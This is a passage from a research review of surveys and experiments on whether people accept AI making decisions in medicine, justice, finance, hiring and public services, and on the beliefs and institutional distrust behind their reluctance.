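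Whether ChatGPT was responsible is harder to tell, because the difference between two surveys is a sum of several things:

change in answers = effect of ChatGPT + earlier trend + other events + change in what people understood by "AI"

Baumann and colleagues measured only the total change in acceptance, and they say their study does not identify causes. A third survey, from 2020 for example, would have shown whether acceptance was already falling. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) has the same weakness because it relies on only two surveys of elected officials, from spring 2022 and mid-2023.

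Baumann and colleagues found that women's acceptance of AI fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, while men's fell significantly only for loans. In March 2023 UBS took over Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two biggest banks, in an emergency rescue. The crisis might have put people off automated lending whatever they thought of chatbots.

Researchers usually test a supposed cause by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not. By the summer of 2023 that was impossible in Switzerland, because only 54 survey respondents (3.6%) had never heard of ChatGPT. About 45% had tried it, but people who try a new technology differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not isolate ChatGPT's effect.

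In Pew's American polling, concern about AI jumped 14 points in 2023 after a flat stretch. This makes it less likely that the Swiss drop continued a steady earlier trend, and a purely Swiss cause such as the bank rescue cannot explain the American jump. ChatGPT and the publicity around it are therefore the most plausible cause of most of the Swiss drop. It is unclear how much was due to the product and how much to the publicity, because AI's share of Swiss news coverage roughly tripled in the same period.

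Even this would not mean that people had changed their minds about automated loans or diagnoses, because the second survey may have measured opinion about a different kind of AI. The definition people read mentioned Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but by 2023 many of them may have pictured a chatbot that makes things up.

Baumann and colleagues also conclude that the gap in acceptance between more and less educated people widened, but their evidence for this is weaker. Averaged over the seven decisions, and with other characteristics held constant, university graduates scored 0.04 points higher than people with other advanced qualifications in 2022 and 0.15 points higher in 2023. Only the 2023 gap was statistically significant, and the 0.11-point increase has a standard error of about √(0.067² + 0.058²) ≈ 0.09, so it could easily be noise.

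All these figures are too old to show current acceptance, but they show how quickly it can change. Later American data suggest that it has changed unevenly. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who think AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but hardly changed for hiring recommendations. These are opinions about AI's competence rather than about whether it should decide, but hiring stood out in the Swiss answers too.

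### Medicine, courts, public services and holidays

In late July, Ipsos (2026) asked Americans whether they would trust humans, AI, humans using AI, or none of these to carry out each of 11 functions. People could choose more than one answer, so most of the rows below add up to more than 100%.

| Function | Humans | AI | Humans using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control air traffic | 64% | 8% | 26% |
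| Evaluate new medications | 58% | 11% | 32% |
| Screen job applicants | 59% | 16% | 29% |
| Identify potential criminal activity | 49% | 16% | 36% |
| Read medical test results | 59% | 18% | 33% |
| Plan vacation itineraries | 53% | 25% | 33% |
| Analyse business data | 40% | 30% | 42% |
| Create advertising content | 44% | 31% | 37% |

The order is roughly what one would expect, with planes and drugs at one end and adverts at the other. But even for a holiday, where the stakes are low, twice as many people trust humans as trust AI. Only for business data do more people trust humans and AI together than humans alone, and the difference is too small to mean much. The Swiss preference for combining the two seems at odds with this, but the wording probably explains the difference. Ipsos asked whom people trust, and someone can trust a doctor to read a scan while accepting that a doctor with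 AI might be better.

Researchers have come to opposite conclusions about medicine. Biały and colleagues found that across many surveys people expect more good from AI in healthcare than in any other field. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which acceptance of AI is among the lowest in medicine. Both can be right, because people may want AI to improve diagnosis without wanting AI to diagnose them. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found the same split in Pew's June 2026 survey. Americans were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, mostly with a human reviewing its work, but 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Of the tasks Pew listed, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on health insurance claims.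 Deciding a claim requires less medical skill than making a diagnosis, but it settles who pays, and patients may suspect that an insurer would use AI to pay less.

**Justice.** In a 2018 Pew survey that Biały and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use an algorithm to assess the risk posed by people up for parole. The 2026 Rutgers figures also show opposition to using AI in parole decisions.

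A recent German survey is an exception. In June 2025, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 2026) gave 488 people a story about a tenant and a landlord who each consult a generative AI tool about their rights, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits of using AI outweigh the risks, and the average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation. Both averages are slightly above the neutral point of 3, with a standard error of about 0.05.

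Oddly, replacing the judge scored no worse than giving advice. People rated both after reading a single story, so they may have carried their first answer over to the second. Their answers did differ when they described the risks in their own words. Errors by the AI came first for both tasks, but the lack of a human element came second for mediation and third for advice. The most common benefit was help with procedure for advice and saving time for mediation.

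Respondents probably gave a mild verdict mainly because the case was a rent dispute, which puts money at stake rather than liberty. One wrote, "In simple cases, such as this rental dispute, I see advantages". The scenario also left open whether the AI's solution would be binding. An earlier German survey of 71 AI tasks, which Kieslich and colleagues cite, described one task only as deciding on legal cases, and people saw high risk and little benefit in it. The sample in the rent study may also have made the verdict milder. Its respondents came from an online panel that anyone can join, and 259 of the 858 who started gave up before the end of a questionnaire that required a good deal of writing.

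**Public services.** People's willingness to accept AI in public services seems to depend more on what the service does than on the state providing it. In a Japanese experiment from 2020, people trusted a government chatbot much more to answer questions about sorting waste than to support parents. In a German experiment from the same year, people consistently considered administrative decisions made entirely by AI illegitimate, but saw decisions as more legitimate when AI supported an official. Biały and colleagues conclude from such studies that citizens want government to use AI only for routine tasks.

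**Finance.** Loans and insurance premiums were among the more acceptable uses of AI in Switzerland. But in the 2018 Pew survey, 68% of Americans found it unacceptable to give people a personal finance score based on many types of consumer data. The Swiss scenarios mentioned only credit history and past claims, which are clearly relevant to the decision. The surveys covered different countries and years, so they aren't directly comparable, but people may object more to the data a computer uses than to a computer judging their finances.

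People are most willing to leave household chores to AI. Even so, only 48% supported this in the first wave of the Rutgers survey, in late 2024. In the same wave, 57% disapproved of AI performing surgery and 53% disapproved of AI driving vehicles (Rutgers' *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI’s Rising Influence*).

### What makes a decision harder to hand over

The stakes seem to explain only part of which decisions people will leave to AI. People are less willing to let AI handle air traffic control, parole or ending therapy than to let it handle adverts or detect fake news. Biały and colleagues describe a 2020 American study in which the gap in trust between human and AI doctors was larger for more serious diseases. But the Swiss accepted AI more readily for diagnosing patients than for choosing job candidates, even though a wrong diagnosis can kill someone.

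That example also counts against reversibility as a general explanation. People may well be more reluctant to leave AI the decisions that nobody can undo, but the evidence for this is weak. Biały and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people's willingness to follow a robot's instructions depended heavily on whether they could reverse the effects. Releasing a prisoner and ending a therapy also fit this pattern, but those decisions have high stakes too, and none of the surveys varied reversibility and stakes separately.

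People's reluctance to leave hiring to AI makes more sense if they object to AI judging a person. Choosing a candidate or releasing a prisoner involves an opinion about someone's character and future, while setting an insurance premium from past claims looks like arithmetic. Experiments going back to 2018 support this distinction. People also doubt AI's moral judgement in general. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens in the spring and found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32% and 56%. An objection to AI judging people can't explain everything either, because Ipsos found the least trust in AI for air traffic control, which involves very little judgement of people. People seem reluctant to hand over decisions that are dangerous or personal, and parole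 decisions are both.

Surveys on surveillance suggest that purpose also matters, even when the technology is the same. In a 2024 American study that Biały and colleagues describe, more than 80% supported AI that assesses risk in emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45% supported using it to assess whether someone may commit a violent crime, and 36% supported using it to assess whether someone may break immigration law. Almost 80% supported using number-plate readers to follow a car that police suspect was involved in a crime, but fewer than 30% supported using them to identify the owners of vehicles at polling places. Accuracy can hardly explain that difference, since reading a number plate is equally easy in both cases.

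Keeping a human involved makes most decisions easier to accept. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people rated tasks from nine areas of life and work. On average, they trusted humans working with AI (3.43) about as much as human workers (3.41), and they trusted AI alone less (3.02). The 2,601 ratings came from only 289 people, recruited through a paid survey site and the researchers' own contacts. Most of them knew AI well, so the public may trust mixed teams less than they did.

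Surveys do not always find a preference for human control, even over weapons. A 2024 Japanese survey found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. In a 2015 American experiment, support for autonomous weapons was 41% when the researchers described the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they described them as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. Choice can matter too. In the 2020 study of AI doctors, letting people choose between an AI and a human doctor, while strongly nudging them towards the AI, raised their trust in the AI, but telling them that AI was better at diagnosis did not.

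A 2024 American study found that people generally preferred human judges to AI, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, possibly because they were comparing AI with worse experiences of human judges.

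## Beliefs about AI that lower acceptance

Researchers have proposed five beliefs to explain why people refuse to leave decisions to AI: that it will repeat its mistakes, that it lacks human judgement, that it ignores what is unique about a person, that nobody can understand it, and that it should not make moral trade-offs. Most of the experiments date from 2015 to 2022. They usually asked about a statistical formula or an imagined program, and few participants had ever used a capable AI, so the results reflect what people thought then.

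Experimenters usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If patients rate a doctor 5.0 on average and an AI 4.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then d is −0.5 for the AI. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 comparisons of AI with humans, covering 76,142 participants, and found an average d of −0.21, a small preference for humans. But results varied enormously between studies, and the interval that should contain the true effect in a new study runs from −1.20 to 0.78 (*Descriptive Statistics*, the output of their analysis). People strongly reject AI in some settings and strongly prefer it in others, and a good explanation has to account for some of that variation.

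### An algorithm that errs will keep erring

Researchers had known for decades that simple formulas usually forecast better than human experts, and that people often preferred the experts anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes was part of the reason.

In their first experiment, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They used eight facts about each past business student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the student had done compared with classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data. They randomly assigned participants to make 15 forecasts and learn the true answers, see the model's 15 forecasts and the true answers, do both, or do neither. Each participant then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students,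 at $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38.

People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also watched it beat them. A convenient measure is φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. Comparing people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model:

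φ = √(χ² / N) = √(39.94 / 271) ≈ 0.38

Three more experiments had the same result. In one, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and φ was 0.23. In the other two, 410 and 1,036 online workers ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers. People's errors on that task were almost twice as large as the model's, and φ was lower, at 0.12 and 0.15. The model's larger advantage may have weakened the reaction, but the participants also came from a different pool, which could explain the difference.

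Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from a person's. In the admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 if they had not practiced and 2.47 if they had made 15 forecasts, a difference that could be due to chance.

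There is less evidence that people think a machine will keep making mistakes. The researchers asked participants to compare themselves, or another person, with the model on a scale where 5 meant that the human was much better. Participants rated humans higher on learning from mistakes (3.7 to 3.9) and on getting better with practice (3.6 to 3.9). But nobody tested whether people who believed this more strongly were more likely to abandon the model. The belief was also correct, since the model was a fixed formula.

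A double standard fits people's choice to turn away from the model better than disappointment does. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 15, and people who made forecasts lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates roughly halved, so people did learn from their own errors. They were still far too optimistic about the model when they turned away from it, so excessive pessimism about its accuracy cannot explain the choice. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also bet on the human.

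Later work supports the double standard. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans after an error, whatever its context or severity. Acceptance also depends a good deal on what people hear about performance. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, d was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well, and −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, when the AI performed better. The coders recorded no performance level in 275 of the 440 comparisons, so many participants probably relied on their own assumptions.

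### Tasks that need human judgement, and people who are not average

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. For assigning and scheduling work, which people see as mechanical, participants rated the two equally fair and trustworthy. For hiring and evaluating employees, they rated the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy, saying it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements.

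The result fits the surveys, in which hiring is one of the decisions people are least willing to hand over to AI. But Lee varied the whole task, and hiring differs from scheduling in other ways, including how much is at stake. Castelo and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a 2019 paper, which *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises as showing that consumers respond differently to algorithms depending on whether a task is objective or subjective.

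In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed that a different belief lowers acceptance of medical AI. They called it uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case. In one experiment, they offered business students a free stress assessment. When a doctor was to make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with about a quarter when a computer was. In another experiment, resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised. That experiment is better evidence than Lee's because it changed what people believed about the machine while keeping the task the same.

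The belief is accurate for some systems, including the one SCHUFA used to score OQ. A lending officer also generalises from past customers, but an applicant can at least imagine persuading the officer.

Pooled data provide only weak evidence that either belief lowers acceptance. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average d is −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones. The average is −0.24 when the AI does not recognise what is unique about a person and −0.13 when it does. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.37 and p = 0.19).

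The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans (d = 0.27) only when they both believed AI was more capable and saw no need for personalisation. Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

That gap of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task needed personalisation. A coder who already knows that patients are wary of AI diagnosis may well decide that diagnosis needs a personal touch, in which case the rating would partly reflect the result it is meant to explain. The personalisation rating also covered both "human sensitivity" and "a personalized approach", so it cannot separate Lee's explanation from Longoni's. The −0.50 figure combines tasks where people doubt the AI's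 ability with tasks that call for personalisation.

The two meta-analyses do not necessarily conflict, because Zehnle and colleagues recorded whether the AI took account of a person's uniqueness, while the other team recorded whether the task required it to. People might strongly prefer a human for personal tasks and be only slightly reassured when a company says its AI treats everyone as an individual.

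### Nobody can understand it

People often reject algorithms because they see them as black boxes, even when the algorithms get better results, according to work by Romain Cadario and colleagues cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Patients rarely notice that a doctor's reasoning is opaque too. In a 2021 study of medical AI, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks a scan for skin cancer, then asked them to explain it. Trying to explain lowered people's sense of understanding more for the doctor than for the algorithm, because they had wrongly assumed they knew how a doctor thinks.

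Protte and Mir Djawadi tested opacity in an experiment with real money. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it, and they could earn more by lying because higher reports paid more. A human or a machine might then check the report, and those caught lying were fined heavily. Half the participants were told exactly how the check worked, and the rest got an ambiguous description.

When the rules were clear, people cheated about as much under a machine as under a human. When the rules were ambiguous, they cheated significantly more under the machine, and they tended either to report honestly or to claim the maximum. But cheating an opaque machine is not quite the same as refusing to accept it. Participants may have thought the machine was easy to fool, or felt less ashamed of being caught by it, and neither is an objection to machines checking reports.

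If opacity were a main cause of aversion to AI, explaining the AI should reduce it. Only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 comparisons included an explanation, and their average effect was −0.22, compared with −0.21 for the rest. With so few comparisons, the analysis could miss a moderate effect in either direction, so individual experiments on explanations are more informative.

### Machines should not make moral trade-offs

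In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the outcomes were good. They attributed this to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. A year later Arthur Jago found that people expected humans to make more ethical decisions than algorithms in five domains.

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, noted that neither earlier project had shown that people object *more* when a decision is more morally relevant. If people object equally to an algorithm choosing adverts and one choosing which patients get a drug, morality has little to do with their objection. Dietvorst and Bartels also offered a new explanation, that people expect an algorithm to maximise some measurable result and ignore everything else, such as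 a promise or a duty not to harm. People may accept this in a route planner but object to it in an insurer.

In the first of five preregistered experiments with American online workers, 707 people rated how likely a human and an algorithm at a health insurer were to decide purely by maximising measurable outcomes. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions tested, from adverts to prescriptions.

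Another 706 people read that the insurer might hand one of these decisions to an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (would not switch insurer) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.81 when the algorithm would choose who receives adverts and 3.38 when it would decide whether to cover a prescribed medicine. The more people saw a decision as a moral one, the more inclined they were to switch. The correlation was 0.42 between individuals' answers and 0.93 between the averages for the seven decisions, but a correlation between seven averages is often high.

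Dietvorst and Bartels ran two further experiments, with 201 and 405 people, on allocating things to groups, from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue in a flood. They told participants that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. In the first of these experiments, participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. The average ranged from 4.4, slightly in favour of the algorithm, for the decision people thought least morally relevant, to 3.1, in favour of the human, for the one they thought most morally relevant.

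The larger of the two also helps answer a question that opinion surveys leave open, whether people care about the stakes of a decision or about its nature. The researchers asked how high the stakes were and how serious a mistake would be, as well as how closely the decision touched on right and wrong. Moral conviction predicted a preference for a human even after they accounted for the decision's importance. Importance added little to the prediction, and nothing detectable when they compared people judging the same decision.

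In the last experiment, Dietvorst and Bartels told 1,605 people that an insurer was replacing the employee who decided which prescriptions to cover. The replacement was either a human or an algorithm. To manipulate the supposed cause, they told half the participants that the replacement would be trained to maximise measurable outcomes. The table shows the average intention to switch insurer, on a scale from 1 to 5, among participants who passed a comprehension check.

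| New decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People objected to a human who maximised. The instruction to maximise made less difference for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected it to do so. The gap between human and algorithm fell from 0.81 points to 0.42 (from a d of about 0.8 to about 0.4), so roughly half the objection to the algorithm seems to come from the belief that it maximises. The rest might reflect other beliefs about machines, or a suspicion that a trained employee would still bend the rules for a desperate patient.

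The researchers assigned the instruction at random, so this is stronger evidence than a questionnaire about a mediator could provide. Its main weakness is the insurance setting. The text did not say which outcomes the insurer would maximise, and many readers probably assumed profit. Some of the apparent objection to machines may have been distrust of the insurer.

### Where people prefer the machine

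Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore's 2019 paper on algorithm appreciation used tasks with a numerical answer, such as estimating a person's weight from a photograph. Participants made a guess, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was the same number for everyone, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

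weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised that the answer is 170, and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Logg's findings are consistent with the 2015 error experiments because Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes. The control group in the admissions experiment didn't either, and they were more confident in the model (3.04) than in themselves (2.70). People seem to start out with some faith in algorithms for numerical work and lose it when they see errors.

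Acceptance also depends on which human the AI is compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people preferred a human expert to AI (d = −0.27) but were indifferent between AI and a non-expert (d = 0.01). Many of the decisions people care about most involve a doctor, a judge or an experienced manager, so we can learn little about those decisions from evidence that people value an algorithm's advice over a stranger's guess.

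People may also prefer AI in some moral roles. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish making a moral decision from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that somebody else has made. For example, a clothing company that has signed up to a ban on forced labour needs someone to check its suppliers. In four experiments, participants read about a company that gave a compliance job either to an AI called Evalu8 or to a human, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy from the company. When the company was a bank, the rating also included how appropriate the agent's actions seemed.

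| Participants | Company | AI | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 259 online | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| 203 students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| 193 students | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| 299 online | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| 601 online, told nothing about the agent's past | Athletic shoes | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| Same experiment, told the agent had put money before ethics | Athletic shoes | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

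The proposed reason is that people suspect a human of ulterior motives and see none in a machine. In the bank experiment, participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.36 out of 7 and the AI's at 3.02. That experiment only measured suspicion, which can't establish that suspicion caused the preference for AI, so the researchers tried to manipulate it in the 601-person experiment. If motives explain the preference, telling people that either agent had previously put money before ethics should have closed the gap. The gap barely changed, at 0.30 points instead of 0.32. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still suspected the human more than the AI after reading this, so the test was not clean, and the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

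The scenarios also favoured the AI. Participants learned that the company paid its executives according to profit, and in the shoe scenarios one of those executives checked compliance. It is reasonable to prefer a machine to a person with a bonus at stake, but participants might not prefer it to an independent inspector.

In the fifth experiment, the human had a name and was no longer called an "executive", and 302 people were asked directly whether the AI or the human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for upholding existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. The first average came from 153 people, with a standard deviation of 38.4 and a standard error of about 3.1, so it is not detectably different from the midpoint of 50. Evenly spread answers would have had a standard deviation of only about 29, so many people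 must have chosen one end of the scale or the other.

Consumers object to AI much less in moral compliance than in moral decision-making, though they don't generally rate it above humans at compliance. This fits Dietvorst and Bartels's explanation. People seem to dislike machines that maximise because they trade rules off against better results, and a machine that applies an agreed rule doesn't do that.

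### Do these beliefs survive daily use of AI?

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI has weakened over time. *Descriptive Statistics* breaks the change down by type of response, and the table shows the average effect size (d) for what people thought of the AI (mostly its competence), how they felt about it and what they did.

| Response | Before 2010 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
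| Thoughts | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.71 | no estimate | −0.32 | −0.19 |

In the latest period, people rated AI as competent as humans but felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less willing to use it. If that is right, beliefs about ability no longer explain much of the remaining aversion. The trend could also partly reflect changes in what researchers studied. For example, after the 2019 papers on algorithm appreciation, more of them may have chosen tasks that people expect computers to do well. The figures for the years before 2010 are based on only 14 comparisons.

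The data are also too old to settle the question. The newest study appeared in 2023, and most participants had probably never used a chatbot. Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks in more realistic studies, but the results for individual realistic features do not clearly support this. Aversion was a little weaker when participants had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23). It was a little stronger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and with richer materials than text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of these differences is statistically significant.

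Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from polls. Gallup's figures on driving, advice and hiring suggest that doubts about AI's competence are fading for some tasks but lasting where people think a task requires judging a person. In Quinnipiac's polling, trust in AI's information held steady while many more Americans used AI for research and presumably saw it make mistakes. A simple version of the 2015 finding would predict that seeing those mistakes lowered trust. Daily use may also show people enough correct answers to offset the errors, or perhaps chatbot users never expected perfection.

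Moral objections seem more persistent, since few Americans told YouGov in 2026 that they trust AI to make ethical decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels's participants preferred a human for moral decisions even after reading that the algorithm was equally accurate, so better AI seems unlikely to change their minds. Familiarity with technology doesn't reliably reduce aversion either. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, which matches the lower trust in advanced economies in the Melbourne survey.

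### Ranking the beliefs

The ranking below weighs how directly researchers tested each belief, how well pooled data support it, and whether it still seems to matter.

1. The belief that machines should not make moral trade-offs has the best evidence. Dietvorst and Bartels changed the supposed cause at random in a large sample, and the 2026 compliance research found the same dislike of machines deciding what is right. The main doubt is that almost all of these choices were hypothetical.
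2. Seeing an algorithm err turned people away in four experiments with real money, which is better evidence of behaviour than any other belief has. It comes second because the belief that the machine will not learn is only a likely explanation, and because people now judge AI's competence less harshly.
3. Longoni and colleagues tested the belief that AI ignores what is unique about a person by describing the AI differently, and resistance disappeared. Their studies were about medicine, however, and the pooled difference is small enough to be chance.
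4. The belief that AI cannot do tasks needing human judgement matches what people say about hiring and parole. But the experiments compare tasks that differ in many ways, and subjective tasks provoke barely more aversion than objective ones in the pooled data. The order of this belief and the previous one is close to a toss-up.
5. Opacity has the weakest support as a cause of refusal. People do find AI hard to understand, but they understand doctors less well than they think, and the auditing experiment measured cheating, which is some way from refusing to accept a decision.

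## Distrust of the companies and governments behind AI

In the insurance experiments, some of the apparent objection to algorithms may have been distrust of the insurer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, attributes the public's negative opinion of AI to a broader distrust. According to *AI was supposed to win people over by now* (Perez, 2026), he called that opinion a "crisis of trust" and said that people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry.

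Some figures suggest that people judge whoever runs the AI as well as the AI itself. Morning Consult, a commercial pollster, compared Americans' trust in AI across different users in its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). Personal use was the only category that more people trusted than distrusted. A chatbot is no less accurate when a bank uses it, so accuracy probably explains little of that difference.

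Some people also seem to avoid chatbots because they distrust the companies behind them. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 2,502 adults who do not use chatbots why not. Worry about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%. This is mostly a worry about the company, though some people may have had hackers in mind. Doubt about accuracy was a major reason for 45%, and lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%. The reasons people give are not always the real causes.

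### Opinions of AI companies, their leaders and regulators

In the same survey, Pew asked all 5,119 respondents how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the US government to regulate it effectively. The table shows the percentages for August 2024 and February 2026.

| Confidence | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
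|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Quite a bit | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Some | 24 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Not too much | 39 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| None | 20 | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Not sure | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

In 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in companies and 67% had little or none in the government. Low confidence is milder than distrust. Someone who thinks a company means well but is moving too fast could answer "not too much", and so could someone who thinks regulators are honest but lack expertise. Still, only 8% had quite a bit or a great deal of confidence in companies, and only 5% in the government.

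Opinion of companies looks unchanged since 2024, but Democrats and Republicans have moved apart. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in companies. The parties did not meaningfully differ two years earlier. Axios (2026) found the same split in the yearly ranking of company reputations it produces with the Harris Poll. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

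Party matters even more for opinions of the government. The share of Republicans without confidence in its regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%, evidently because the White House changed hands between the two surveys. But distrust extends beyond the current administration. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, described by The Washington Times (2026), found that voters trust neither party to deal with AI. The Stanford HAI report found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The global average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%.

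Many people say they have no opinion of those who develop AI when a poll offers that option. In its March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 5% of Americans think the people leading AI's development represent their interests, 47% think they don't, and 46% don't know enough to say. The share who think they don't was 37% in April 2025.

*AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026), a Euronews article from August, reports a survey in which individual leaders got worse results. For each of nine AI leaders, most of the 1,088 respondents did not trust that person to act responsibly. The share who did not ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, with Amodei at around 75%.

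Lahiri presents this as a finding about the public, but Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs overwhelmingly distrusted by young* reports that the poll, by CNBC and Generation Lab, covered only 18- to 34-year-olds, the age group whose opinion of AI has soured most. Someone who has never heard of Alex Karp can also truthfully say they do not trust him. Three-quarters of these young adults distrust Anthropic's chief executive, yet the company ranks 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the Axios ranking. A person can like a company's product and distrust its boss, but the two polls also covered different people.

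Most Americans in a February *Economist* poll thought companies were investing too much in AI, and 58% had little or no trust in AI itself (YouGov, 2026).

British opinion of AI companies is low too. Three in five Britons are not fans of them, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular. The accountancy firm EY asked about companies that use AI rather than those that build it. According to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* (2026), 43% of its British respondents trusted these companies, and 41% trusted government agencies to manage AI-related data. Opinion of these organisations, which make the decisions about people, seems less hostile, though the questions were too different for a proper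 comparison.

### How distrust could lead people to refuse a decision

People may suspect the motives of whoever runs the AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May. Large majorities thought AI companies encourage people to use AI in order to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier. The survey doesn't show whether these suspicions make people refuse AI decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues' compliance experiment comes closer, because it randomly assigned some participants to learn that the agent had put money before ethics. This news caused their willingness to buy to drop by about 1.35 points out of 7, whether the agent was an AI or a human. However, the participants were judging the agent's own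 record, and people might react differently to a bad record at the company that built the AI.

People may also refuse AI decisions because they doubt anyone will answer for mistakes. In the refused loan case from the first section, SCHUFA told OQ that its clients made the decisions, while her lender had acted on SCHUFA's score. Patients could be in a similar position if a hospital blames its software supplier. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* (2026) asked 2,093 British adults about oversight, consent and accountability when the National Health Service uses AI in clinical decisions, and found strong demand for regulation. In the United States, 76% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI. These are opinions about how things ought to work, and they don't show even a correlation with acceptance. A researcher could test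 the idea by describing the same AI decision to all participants and varying at random whether a named organisation must pay for errors.

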